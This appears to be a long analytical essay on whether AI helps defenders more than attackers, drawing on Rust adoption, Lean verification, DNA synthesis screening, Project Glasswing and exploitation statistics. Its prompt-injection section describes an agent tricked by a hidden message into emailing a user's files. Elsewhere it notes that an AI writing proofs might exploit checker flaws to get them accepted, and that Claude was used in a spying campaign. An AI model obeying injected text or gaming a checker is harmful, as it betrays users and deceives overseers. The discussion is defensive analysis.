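If flaws last 2.5 years on average, five-year-old code has about 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. Google puts the factor at 3.4, using the longer lifetimes from a study of open-source software. New code is therefore the main source of flaws. In Google's simulation of a growing system that takes ten years to switch to a memory-safe language, memory-safety flaws become rarer even while unsafe code is still increasing.

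This decay depends on repairs, so a phone or factory controller that no longer receives updates keeps its flaws. The flaws that matter most may also last much longer than average. If every flaw had the same chance of discovery each year and lasted 2.5 years on average, only about 2 percent would survive for more than nine and a half years. In the 2017 study of one group's zero-days, a quarter lasted that long. Attackers may therefore hold the flaws that past methods were worst at finding, and AI tools could find many more of them in old code.

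The evidence on new code is stronger. Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has about 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in its C and C++ code. The Rust estimate comes from a single flaw in about five million lines, and there has been less time to find flaws in new code. But even with five flaws instead of one, the difference would be a thousandfold.

About 4 percent of Android's Rust code is "unsafe", meaning that programmers have turned off some of the checks, often because the code has to control hardware directly. If those 200,000 lines were as faulty as C code, they would contain about 200 memory-safety flaws. Google had found one, which it caught before release. A separate protection in Android's memory system would have stopped attackers from exploiting it, so layered defenses are still useful where Rust has eliminated most memory-safety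 flaws.

Rust seems to have sped up programmers at Google, although security measures usually slow them down. Engineers had to roll back medium-sized and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as similar C++ changes, and spent about 25 percent less time reviewing Rust code. The main obstacle to switching is the code that already exists, and Vander Stoep expects C and C++ to persist.

### Proving that a program is correct

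Memory-safe languages rule out one kind of error, while formal verification aims to rule out every departure from an exact description of what a program should do. Programmers write the description as a mathematical statement, and a computer checks a proof that the program satisfies it for every possible input, not just those tried in ordinary testing.

A recent example is lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. One of its main theorems is that compressing any file smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original file. In April 2026 a programmer had an AI agent attack a version of lean-zip without telling it that the code came with proofs. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, about 106 million test runs found no memory errors in the program's own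 code, which is impressive because older compression programs have had such errors for decades.

The agent did find two bugs, both in code the proofs didn't cover. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads a file's label. A tiny file labeled as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) long made the program run out of memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses and every proof assumes to be correct.

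A proof covers only what its authors specified. The theorem about compression would also be true of a program that returned every file unchanged and so saved no space. To verify a hospital's records system, people would have to state exactly who may read which record in every circumstance, and a system proven to match that statement would reproduce any mistake in it.

The software that checks proofs can be wrong too. Patrick Hulin, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, found a flaw in Lean's kernel, the small core that decides whether a proof is valid. A malicious program could have used it to make the kernel accept a false theorem. Lean (2026) fixed the flaw in July 2026 and six days later fixed another of the same kind, which worked even against the tool Lean recommends for checking proofs from people who might be dishonest. An honest programmer is unlikely to trigger either flaw by accident. The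 flaws matter more if AI agents write the proofs, because an agent under pressure to get a proof accepted might find such a shortcut.

Verification therefore narrows the attack surface but doesn't eliminate it. After a successful proof, defenders can focus on the description, the runtime and the checker rather than every line of every program.

### Guarding DNA synthesis

Biologists can't make living things safer the way programmers can rewrite software in a safer language, so defenders in biology rely more on chokepoints. The best known is the manufacture of DNA. Many projects that begin with a digital design, whether benign or harmful, need a company to turn it into physical DNA.

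Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with databases of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it matches, they check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to order it, since vaccine developers and people who design diagnostic tests often need such sequences.

The customer check is also expensive when real threats are rare. If 1 order in 100,000 were malicious and the software wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless orders, staff would have to investigate about 1,000 innocent customers for every malicious one. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites an estimate of £0.95 per order for checking customers who buy gene-length DNA, and reports that few companies have adopted full screening and that cost is a major barrier.

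The consortium set its voluntary standards in 2009. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* reported in 2024 that its members represented most of the world market, but that no country required screening by law. The United Kingdom, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union have since put forward guidance or legislation, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*.

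Even with most of the market covered, some companies don't screen, so voluntary screening works best against attackers who don't know which ones those are. A law requiring every company in a country to screen would remove that option there, though attackers could still look for a company abroad that doesn't.

The software itself works well on known threats. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sent the developers of several screening tools a test set without revealing the answers. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every tool caught more than 95 percent of the sequences of concern and classified more than 97 percent of all sequences correctly. Some disagreements between tools arose because their developers define a dangerous sequence differently.

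AI exposed a gap that such tests don't cover. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, 2025), Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and their colleagues used freely available AI tools to design versions of a toxin, and thousands of the designs got past the screening software. The team worked only in computer simulation, so the result shows a weakness in the software but not that the designs would have been toxic.

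The researchers kept the problem quiet while they fixed it. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, they spent ten months developing a repair with screening companies and others, then distributed it to DNA manufacturers around the world before publishing. The main advantage of working at a chokepoint was that the team could protect a large part of the industry by updating a handful of programs, whereas a software company that repairs a flaw has to wait for millions of users to install the update.

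The repair has held up so far. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) put four of the repaired tools through a harder test. Two did well without any changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. Separate laboratory work with harmless proteins suggested that the design tools tested may not be good enough to make proteins that both function and escape the repaired software. But Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve. They want software that predicts what a sequence does instead of measuring how closely it resembles something on a list, but none is ready for use.

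The chokepoint also protects less if people can bypass it. Some laboratories can now make DNA on benchtop machines instead of ordering it, and *ADAPT* names these machines as one reason the consortium has revised its standards. Any machine sold without built-in screening may stay in use for years.

### Defenses that don't depend on the threat

Air filters and ultraviolet lamps can protect against pathogens that are missing from lists of dangerous sequences because nobody has thought of them. People catch airborne diseases by breathing in tiny particles that someone else breathed out, and a filter traps these particles because of their size and movement, whatever germ they carry. Ultraviolet lamps damage genetic material, which every virus and bacterium has.

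A standard model of airborne infection, the Wells–Riley equation, shows how much cleaner air can help. If dose is the expected amount of infectious material a person inhales, on a scale where an average dose of 1 infects 63 percent of people, then:

chance of infection = 1 − e^(−dose)

In a well-mixed room, the dose of an airborne pathogen that a person inhales is roughly inversely proportional to the rate at which clean air replaces the old. Suppose ventilation replaces the air twice an hour and a person has a 40 percent chance of infection. Adding filters that clean another ten roomfuls an hour would cut the dose to a sixth and the chance of infection to about 8 percent. If everybody also wore a respirator that removed 90 percent of the pathogen from the air they breathed in and out, the dose would fall another hundredfold and the chance of infection to less than 0.1 percent. These figures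 are illustrative, because real rooms mix unevenly and respirators leak when they fit badly.

Building owners can install air filters before an attack, and the filters work before anyone has noticed an outbreak or identified the disease. A vaccine, by contrast, works only against the diseases its makers designed it for.

Cleaner air also changes which of Hirshleifer's rules applies. One company that doesn't screen DNA orders can undo the work of ninety-nine that do, but air filters are worth having even with partial coverage. A school that installs them reduces the spread of disease even if the office next door does nothing, because each infection it prevents leaves one fewer person to infect others. Filters also prevent ordinary colds and flu, so a school has some reason to buy them even if there is never an attack.

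Such defenses still depend on the route the threat takes. Air filters would not have helped the diners at the Oregon salad bars in 1984, who swallowed the bacteria. An ordinary particle respirator would not have stopped the nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. People also catch diseases at home, where they are least likely to wear a respirator. With cleaner air, defenders don't need to predict the germ, but they must still cover the other ways germs spread.

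### When everyone relies on one safeguard

Concentrating defenses in a few places creates single points of failure, where one flaw can affect everyone at once. A flaw in Lean's runtime affects every program that uses it, and Wittmann's team found a gap in screening software that many DNA companies relied on.

This objection is weaker for catastrophic attacks than it seems. Suppose the choice is between 100 companies each running their own safeguard, each with a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, and a single shared safeguard with a 5 percent chance of failing.

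| Arrangement | Chance of at least one failure in a year | Companies exposed in an average year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 separate safeguards | 63% | 1 |
| One shared safeguard | 5% | 5 |

Putting everything behind one safeguard makes the most sense where the weakest-link asymmetry is strongest. Suppose many companies can either each run their own safeguard or share one that is five times more likely to fail than any of the separate ones. The shared safeguard is much better if a single failure anywhere is enough for a catastrophe, but separate safeguards are better if each failure harms only one company.

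The comparison assumes that people know the safeguard's failure rate and that attackers don't concentrate on it. But a shared safeguard is a more valuable target, so defenders should expect more attempts against it and spend some of the money they save on protecting it.

### New weak points in AI agents

While defenders remove old weak points, companies are adding new ones by giving AI systems access to email, files and other software. An ordinary program keeps its instructions separate from its data, but a language model receives both as text. An AI assistant that reads a document for its user may therefore follow instructions that someone has hidden in it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and it can happen without any mistake by the user.

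Majumdar and Chavan explain why this surface is hard to list, let alone defend. Whether a sentence is dangerous can depend on the earlier conversation, the documents the system has retrieved and the tools it may use. A filter that blocks one malicious prompt may not block paraphrases of it. Longer conversations make new attacks possible, and further training can undo earlier protections. Majumdar and Chavan cite a 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev that no fixed set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every possible attack, so they study defenders who keep testing and repairing their systems.

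Because new attacks keep appearing, some may always be open, and how many depends on how quickly testers find them. Suppose one new attack becomes possible each day, and testers have a 1 percent chance each day of finding and blocking each open attack. An attack then stays open for about 100 days on average, so in the long run about 100 are open at any time. Raising the daily chance to 10 percent cuts that number to about ten.

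Repairing whole families of attacks does much more. Suppose testers draw one attack at random from a fixed list in every round. If each repair blocks only the attack they drew, covering all N attacks takes on average:

N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) rounds

If the attacks fall into m families of equal size and one repair blocks a whole family, m replaces N in the formula. Blocking all of 1,000 attacks takes testers an average of about 7,500 rounds if they block them one at a time, and about 29 if they block them in ten families of 100. Google gained the same advantage from memory-safe languages. On a growing surface, a new attack never opens if the defender has already blocked its family.

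It is hard to find repairs that cover a whole family of attacks. Programmers can state exactly what a memory error is, but nobody has an equally exact definition of a malicious instruction. Majumdar and Chavan therefore suggest a more modest check, in which defenders keep a growing list of known attacks that each new version must block, along with harmless requests that it must let through. The harmless requests are needed because a system that refused everything would block every attack. They demonstrated this check in Lean, but such a proof covers only the listed prompts.

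Defenders may not need to close every gap if they can make searching for one unprofitable. In the second half of Majumdar and Chavan's paper, an attacker pays to search for a flaw and benefits for as long as it can use what it finds. The attacker gives up if:

m × μ ≥ v × r / c

Here m is the rate at which the defender finds flaws before an attack, not the number of families, and μ is the rate at which it repairs a successful break-in. The attacker gains v for each day of access, finds flaws at rate r per unit of effort, and pays c per unit. If AI makes searching ten times cheaper, the product on the left must rise tenfold. The defender could achieve this by, for example, making both discovery and repair about 3.2 times faster.

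That is encouraging for a company worried about spies or thieves who need lasting access. It is much less encouraging for catastrophic attacks, because repairing a break-in the same day doesn't help if the attacker can do all the harm in an hour. Against such attacks, the defender has to find the flaws first or avoid creating them.

One way to avoid creating points that need defending is to give an AI agent fewer permissions. Suppose an assistant can read messages from strangers, open private files and send email. An attacker could send it a message that tricks it into emailing them the files, and a filter meant to stop this would have to recognize every way of phrasing the request. If the assistant can't send anything out, that theft fails however the attacker words the message. But then it also can't answer its owner's email, which may be why the owner wanted an assistant.

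## AI as defensive labor

Suppose a hospital has 2,000 computers and three security staff. If checking one machine's settings and logs takes an hour a week, the three can cover about 120 machines, or 6 percent. If an AI agent can do each check for 50 cents, checking all 2,000 costs $1,000 a week, probably less than one staff member's pay.

The hopeful reply to the weakest-link argument is that defenders leave gaps because they can't hire enough skilled people to cover everything, so cheap AI labor should close those gaps. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had found over 500 flaws in open-source programs that experts had missed for decades, and it expected AI to scan much of the world's code in the near future.

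Attackers were short of skilled people too. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that this shortage limited them for over a decade to a few valuable targets or generic automated attacks. In the General Lotto game, if AI makes labor ten times cheaper for both sides, the gains cancel out.

The hopeful argument therefore has to explain why the same labor helps a defender more than an attacker. One reason is that a defender can give its agents the source code, passwords and logs and let them change the system, while an attacker's agents start without that access. Another is that a program may contain a limited number of flaws, so a defender can reach saturation by finding them all, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Defenders may also get the strongest agents first.

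### From a discovered flaw to a repaired computer

Billions of devices use wolfSSL, an open-source program that encrypts their connections. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in it and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates that identify genuine websites. A fake bank site could have looked legitimate. The flaw now has a patch, but protecting users from a flaw like this takes several steps.

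AI helps most with finding flaws, because an agent can read far more code than a person and can often confirm a flaw by making the program fail. The next step is triage, in which someone reproduces the flaw, judges its severity and checks that nobody has already fixed it. An agent can prepare most of this, but the program's maintainers, who are often volunteers, still have to believe the report.

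An agent may write a patch in minutes, but Anthropic reports that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks on average to patch. Maintainers have to understand a change before accepting it, since they will be responsible for it afterwards. They also have to test it, because a certificate check that is too strict could lock out millions of legitimate users, and the existing tests cover only problems that somebody thought of.

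The maintainers then release a new version, and every company that built the old one into a product has to release an update. Finally, someone has to install that update. A browser usually updates itself, but the owner of a router may not know that it contains wolfSSL.

The table uses invented numbers to show how much time AI saves if it speeds up only the technical work.

| Step after discovery | Days without AI | Days with AI |
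|---|---|---|
| Triage | 7 | 2 |
| Writing the patch | 14 | 2 |
| Testing | 7 | 4 |
| Release | 14 | 14 |
| Installation | 45 | 45 |
| Total | 87 | 67 |

In this case, AI makes patch-writing seven times faster but shortens the whole process by less than a quarter. Automatic updates that cut installation from 45 days to five would save twice as much time as AI does. Together, the two changes would reduce the total to 27 days. Installation delays are also especially risky because attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes.

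### What bug-finding systems have achieved

The best controlled test of the technical steps is probably the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, concluded in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in real open-source programs without human help. The organizers had planted the flaws, so they could count the ones that every system missed. Together, the systems analyzed 54 million lines of code, found 77 percent of the planted flaws and patched 61 percent. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA put the average cost of a task at about $152.

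Repairing 61 percent of the flaws at that price would be a great improvement for most software, but it is far from complete coverage. If a program has five flaws and each has an independent 61 percent chance of repair, the chance that all five get repaired is about 8 percent. The percentages combine all seven teams' results, so a defender with only one of the systems would have done worse. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones that have survived years of searching. However, today's models are much stronger than those of 2025.

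Google reported that its Big Sleep agent found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first* credits the testing tools and human reviewers that checked the model's claims as much as the model itself. Google later built CodeMender, an agent that also writes repairs, and said in October 2025 that it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. TechInformed reports that OpenAI launched a similar agent, Aardvark, in late 2025. OpenAI said Aardvark found 92 percent of the known and planted flaws in a set of test projects. These results come from the companies that built the agents, and a high score on known flaws gives little idea of how many unknown ones remain.

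### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software. The program, Project Glasswing, is the largest attempt so far to test the hopeful argument in practice. OpenAI's Daybreak program similarly promotes using AI to review code, anticipate threats and detect attacks. Glasswing is easier to judge because Anthropic publishes a running record of its open-source findings.

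Within a month, Glasswing's partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Mozilla's result is the most encouraging, because one team fixed every flaw it found and most copies of Firefox update themselves. But unless most of those flaws were introduced after the earlier search, that search missed more than nine-tenths of them. A stronger model might find just as many that Mythos Preview missed.

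Open-source projects without Mozilla's staff fared worse. By May 22, Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 flaws in them that it rated as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 of those were serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, including some it passed on unchecked at their request. Maintainers had patched 75, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design fixes.

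Anthropic gave two reasons to expect improvement: most reports were still within the usual 90 days that maintainers get before a flaw becomes public, and some fixes had probably gone uncounted. The first reason no longer applied by November, when VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger. Between September 8 and November 2, the ledger gained 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes.

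The share of findings that have been fixed depends heavily on what counts as a finding:

| What the count includes | Findings | Fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious open-source flaws reported to maintainers, May | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| Everything found in open-source projects, November | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |
| Open-source findings made public, November | 7,349 | 217 | 3% |
| Flaws found by partners and Anthropic, October announcement | over 135,000 | over 9,300 | 7% |

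The 0.6 percent figure is the least informative because the "candidates" include every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checked it (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, found 442 published flaws that it could credit to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. The ledger probably misses many repairs, though not enough to change the overall conclusion.

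The last row comes from Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, which reports that only 33 organizations supplied data. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* adds that the partners' 129,000 flaws were verified and date from April to July. One patch can fix several flaws, so the share of flaws fixed may be higher than 7 percent. Even so, companies that own their code and employ its programmers seem to have left most of these flaws unfixed.

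A more hopeful figure comes from Claude Security, a tool that lets companies scan and repair their own code. Anthropic says customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, compared with 75 serious open-source flaws patched by the same date. The figures count different things, but the contrast supports Anthropic's explanation that open-source repairs are slower because they depend on volunteers and on the process of reporting flaws to them.

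Security expert Bruce Schneier is more suspicious. His *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and objects that Anthropic expects the public to trust figures without the details behind them. Anthropic's ledger partly answers this objection by publishing a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint of the details, for each finding. When the details become public, anyone can check them against the hash. A match proves that Anthropic has not changed its claim, but not that the flaw was real or serious.

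### False reports and tired maintainers

According to Anthropic's ledger, outside reviewers confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they checked. This true-positive rate includes duplicates of known flaws and flaws that maintainers decided not to fix, so it overstates the share of reports that lead to a useful repair.

Anthropic has also started a free service called OSS Scanner, which sends findings, without human review, to open-source maintainers who ask for them. When VulnCheck looked, the developers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity, and not yet assessed nine. Anthropic's own check had much better results. According to The Geek's *Anthropic запустила бесплатный сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода*, Anthropic judged that 85 of 97 serious findings from 48 projects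 met its standard for reporting and only one was false.

Both results can be right. Anthropic checked only findings rated as serious, and people have searched curl's code for years, so the flaws that are easy to find may be gone. A maintainer may also agree that a finding is a bug but see no way for an attacker to benefit from it. Curl is a single project, so its rejections are weak evidence about other projects, but its developers had no stake in the scanner's reputation.

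Even reports of real flaws take time to check. Suppose a project receives 100 reports a month, one in five describes a flaw worth fixing, and each takes three hours to check. Maintainers then spend 300 hours a month checking reports, nearly two people's full-time work, before they repair anything. Reducing false reports helps as much as finding more flaws would.

VulnCheck also noticed that the number of findings marked as duplicates had risen from 2 to 1,670 in two months. Anthropic counts a finding as a duplicate if it is the same flaw as another of its own findings, which suggests that the number rose because the scanners had reported some flaws more than once. These repeats gave maintainers even more to read. VulnCheck instead took the rise as a sign that others were finding and fixing the flaws first.

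### Who can afford to be wrong

*Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first* argues that attackers can tolerate being wrong much more often than defenders can. If one in ten of a model's outputs works, an attacker who tries 22 has a 90 percent chance of at least one success. The failures do the attacker little harm unless they alert somebody. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group had Claude do 80 to 90 percent of the work in a 2025 spying campaign, although the model sometimes made up passwords.

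Mistakes hurt defenders more than attackers. If an agent that disconnects suspicious computers is right 99 percent of the time and handles 1,000 alerts a day, it makes about ten mistakes a day. In a hospital, one of those might disconnect the computers in an operating room. Staff also learn to ignore an agent that makes such mistakes, even when it is right.

The difference depends largely on whether the defender has a reliable test that takes little effort to run. Suppose an agent's patches are right 10 percent of the time and automatic tests accept all the correct ones. If the tests reject 90 percent of wrong patches, 53 percent of the patches that pass are right. That share rises to 92 percent if the tests reject 99 percent of wrong patches, and to 99 percent if they reject 99.9 percent. With good enough tests, a defender can discard most of the patches it generates, just as an attacker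 can tolerate many failed attacks.

AI has sped up the discovery of software flaws more than their repair, partly because flaws are easier to confirm than fixes. Crashing a program is a quick test of whether a flaw is real, but there is usually no equally quick test that a patch has removed the flaw and broken nothing else, so people still have to review patches. For example, TNW (2026) reports that a person must approve every patch in one of Anthropic's scanning programs.

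Defenders can also limit the damage from an AI model's mistakes. *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first* suggests letting the model propose any action but restricting what it can carry out, for example by requiring evidence from the system's own records, limiting how many machines one action can affect and making each action reversible. A defender can tolerate a model mistakenly disconnecting a laptop for ten minutes, but not deleting its files. Attackers don't control the systems they attack, so they can't use these methods to make an unreliable model reliable.

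### Agents against agents

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested AI attackers and defenders against each other in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for practicing hacking. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable computers and had 15 minutes to defend their own and break into the other team's, for a total of 46 team runs. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, both using Claude Sonnet 4.

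| Outcome | Runs | Share of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker got into the other team's computer | 13 | 28.3% |
| The defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| The defender patched a flaw and kept every service running | 11 | 23.9% |
| The same, and nobody broke in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders did almost twice as well as attackers when success required only patching a flaw, a statistically significant difference, but this lead disappeared when success also required working services. Of the 25 teams that patched a flaw, 14 failed to keep all their services running. Some agents changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login.

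Balassone and colleagues conclude that attackers have no inevitable advantage, but their results are also compatible with a large one. When defenders had to meet the strictest standard, attackers did 13 percentage points better. With only 46 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval ranges from about 4 points worse to 30 points better.

The measures are also hard to compare. To succeed in the second row, a defender only has to patch one flaw, which is much easier than patching them all. The strictest standard seems too harsh, though. Attackers did not get into 33 of the 46 computers, but only seven of those count as complete defenses. On the other 26, the defender patched nothing or some service went down.

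Some of the conditions favored defenders. Their agents began with the administrator's password, while the attackers had only a network address. That difference may be realistic, but 15 minutes is short for an attack with many steps, and some agents in AISI's 2026 tests kept working for hours. Balassone and some of his colleagues also work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents. The contests are good evidence that a repair that keeps everything running is much harder than a repair alone, but weak evidence about which side benefits more from today's models.

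### Who gets the help last

Access to the strongest defensive tools varies by organization. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a program with three access levels. According to Punto Informatico, the lowest level, for purely defensive work, requires identity verification and a subscription. Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure and open-source maintainers can apply. The highest level, for testing systems such as power grids, is reserved for organizations that Anthropic vets with the US government.

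A small clinic is unlikely to apply for any of these, and it may have nobody who could use the tools. The same is true of the firms that Murphy and Stone call trailing-edge organizations, which often fail to install the repairs they already have. These organizations could remain exposed even if defensive labor becomes cheap, because a clinic, for example, would still have to trust an agent with its records and accept responsibility for whatever the agent breaks.

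Poorer organizations benefit from other people's repairs. A patch to wolfSSL protects every device that receives it, even if the owner has never heard of Mythos Preview. In Hirshleifer's terms, repairing shared software resembles a best-shot problem because one good repairer is enough, but installing the repair still depends on every owner. Shared patches don't fix wrong settings, old passwords or custom software. AI therefore helps these organizations most when they use standard software that updates itself.

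Anthropic offers open-source maintainers free scans and has put $35 million in credits into a fund for open-source security, according to TNW. Grants will pay for patching flaws, automating repairs and developing designs that close whole classes of attack. Anthropic has argued that looking for flaws one at a time scales poorly, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*.

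### The head start and what ends it

Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, expect AI agents to favor attackers in the short term, though the agents may give more people access to good defenses in the long run. A head start for defenders is meant to get society through the period when attackers have the advantage.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide diffusion an "adaptation buffer". She thinks trying to prevent diffusion permanently would fail or require very intrusive controls. But governments and companies can treat a capability's first appearance as a warning and use the buffer to prepare.

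Giving defenders a head start with AI is a sensible response to diffusion because it doesn't depend on keeping the capability secret forever. But defenders must finish their preparations before attackers gain the same capability. If a project has 100 serious flaws and five months to repair them, a team that spends two weeks on each flaw, one at a time, will fix about 11. Fixing all 100 would take nine or ten such teams, or one team working about nine times as fast.

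The head start ends when attackers get a comparable model, and the first developer can't control when that happens. In June 2026, Anthropic expected models with the hacking skills of Mythos Preview to become more common within six to 12 months, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. Happe and colleagues note that OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5, which had comparable abilities, in April. GPT-5.5's safeguards still hindered attackers, but GLM-5.3, an open and probably weaker model, followed within months, so the head start may have shrunk gradually instead of ending on one date.

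The head start on an individual flaw lasts only until somebody else finds it. Suppose attackers have a 2 percent chance each month of finding a flaw that a defender has reported privately. Over a 90-day reporting period, they have about a 6 percent chance of finding it. If better models raise the monthly chance to 30 percent, the chance over 90 days rises to 66 percent, compared with 30 percent over 30 days. Landolt and colleagues warn about this second case.

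Anthropic says it has shortened its disclosure deadlines because different models increasingly find the same flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, and others after 45. It will negotiate longer periods for flaws in critical infrastructure and for those that require a change to an internet standard.

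A shorter disclosure deadline helps only if it makes people repair flaws faster. If maintainers are already working as fast as they can, a shorter deadline gives attackers the details while users are still exposed. Anthropic says it will include a suggested patch where possible and agree on a workable pace before sending a project many reports at once. But it is also holding serious reports that have already passed the 90-day deadline. Under the new policy, it will give their maintainers 30 more days and then publish the flaws, whether or not they have been repaired.

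## Evidence from cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are the easiest place to check the weakest-link argument because they happen every day and many people record them. The records bear on four of its claims: that attackers need only one way in, that defenders can't cover every one, that the capability to attack is spreading, and that a single success is catastrophic. Most of the figures come from companies that sell protection and so have a reason to make the danger look large, though some of the least alarming figures come from them too.

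### How soon attackers use a new flaw

Most reported software flaws receive a public identifier called a CVE. Analysts can compare the date the CVE appeared with the date of the first known attack.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that in 2025 attackers first used a flaw, on average, seven days before its patch came out. Kutscher is a vice president at Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins for paying clients. Google's earlier figures were 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

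An average like this covers only the flaws that attackers used, and a few early attacks can dominate it. If attackers use nine flaws 20 days after the patch and a tenth 250 days before it, the average is minus seven days, even though owners had 20 days to patch nine of the ten flaws. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a real example of a skewed average. Among 3,164 flaws with published exploit code, the median delay before publication was two days, but the mean was 91 days.

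The average also depends on whether it includes zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before disclosure. The same paper cites a study by Charrier and Weiner of 138 exploited flaws that were disclosed in 2023. The average delay was five days, but this presumably excludes the 97 flaws that attackers used as zero-days. A trend in the average is reliable only if researchers measure it the same way every year.

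A simpler measure is the share of exploited flaws that attackers were already using when the CVE appeared. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) puts it at 24 percent in 2024 and 29 percent in 2025. VulnCheck (2026) reports that it fell to 23 percent in the first half of 2026, when AI hacking skills were improving quickly. The academic study *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found higher shares, between 25 and 57 percent depending on the group of firms, with 41 percent in the largest group. Part of the difference is probably because VulnCheck includes flaws that attackers began exploiting years after publication, while the academic study counts only those published since January 2024.

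On either count, most exploited flaws were public before the first known attack. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because victims rarely publish the exact date of a first attack and some zero-day attacks go unnoticed.

Publication also changes who attacks. Bilge and Dumitras, in another study cited by *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, used data from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had used in secret for an average of 312 days. Once the flaws became public, the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. Publication lets any attacker use a flaw that only a few knew about, but it lets owners protect themselves by installing the repair.

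### Attackers use about one flaw in a hundred

| Flaws counted | Share with evidence of real attacks |
|---|---|
| All published from 1999 to February 2026 (4,610 of 315,354) | 1.5% |
| Disclosed in 2025 | barely 1% |
| First seen exploited in the first half of 2026 (495), compared with all flaws published in that period | 1.4% |
| Found with AI tools (14 of 1,061) | 1.3% |
| Published from Project Glasswing by mid-2026 (1 of 126) | 0.8% |

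The first row combines counts from *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026). The second comes from VulnCheck (2026), the next two from VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), and the last from VulnCheck's web summary of that report. Attackers seem no more likely to exploit flaws that AI finds than other flaws, though many of the AI-found flaws are recent and attackers may still exploit them.

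These low shares count against the idea that a defender must fix every flaw. If attackers use 14 flaws in a thousand, the other 986 do no harm, at least for now. But nobody knows on the day flaws are published which ones attackers will use.

The share, which was 1.9 percent in the first half of 2025, is also falling mainly because people publish more flaws. Attackers began exploiting 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, a yearly rate of 990, compared with 884 in 2025. An attacker who needs only one way in cares about the number of usable flaws, which seems to be rising slowly. Rapid7 (2026), which sells security software, found that new flaws exploitable over the internet without a password or a victim's mistake rose from 1,612 in the second quarter of 2025 to 3,453 a year later. Confirmed exploitation did not rise with them. Attackers may have more openings than they can use, as Herley and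 others argued about earlier cybercrime, or they may not have caught up yet.

The US government's cybersecurity agency publishes a free list of security flaws that attackers are already exploiting. In February 2026 it had 1,513 entries, about one in 200 published flaws. Yet Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of the listed flaws on their systems in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. Organizations had about 50 percent more of these flaws to fix, which explains some of the decline.

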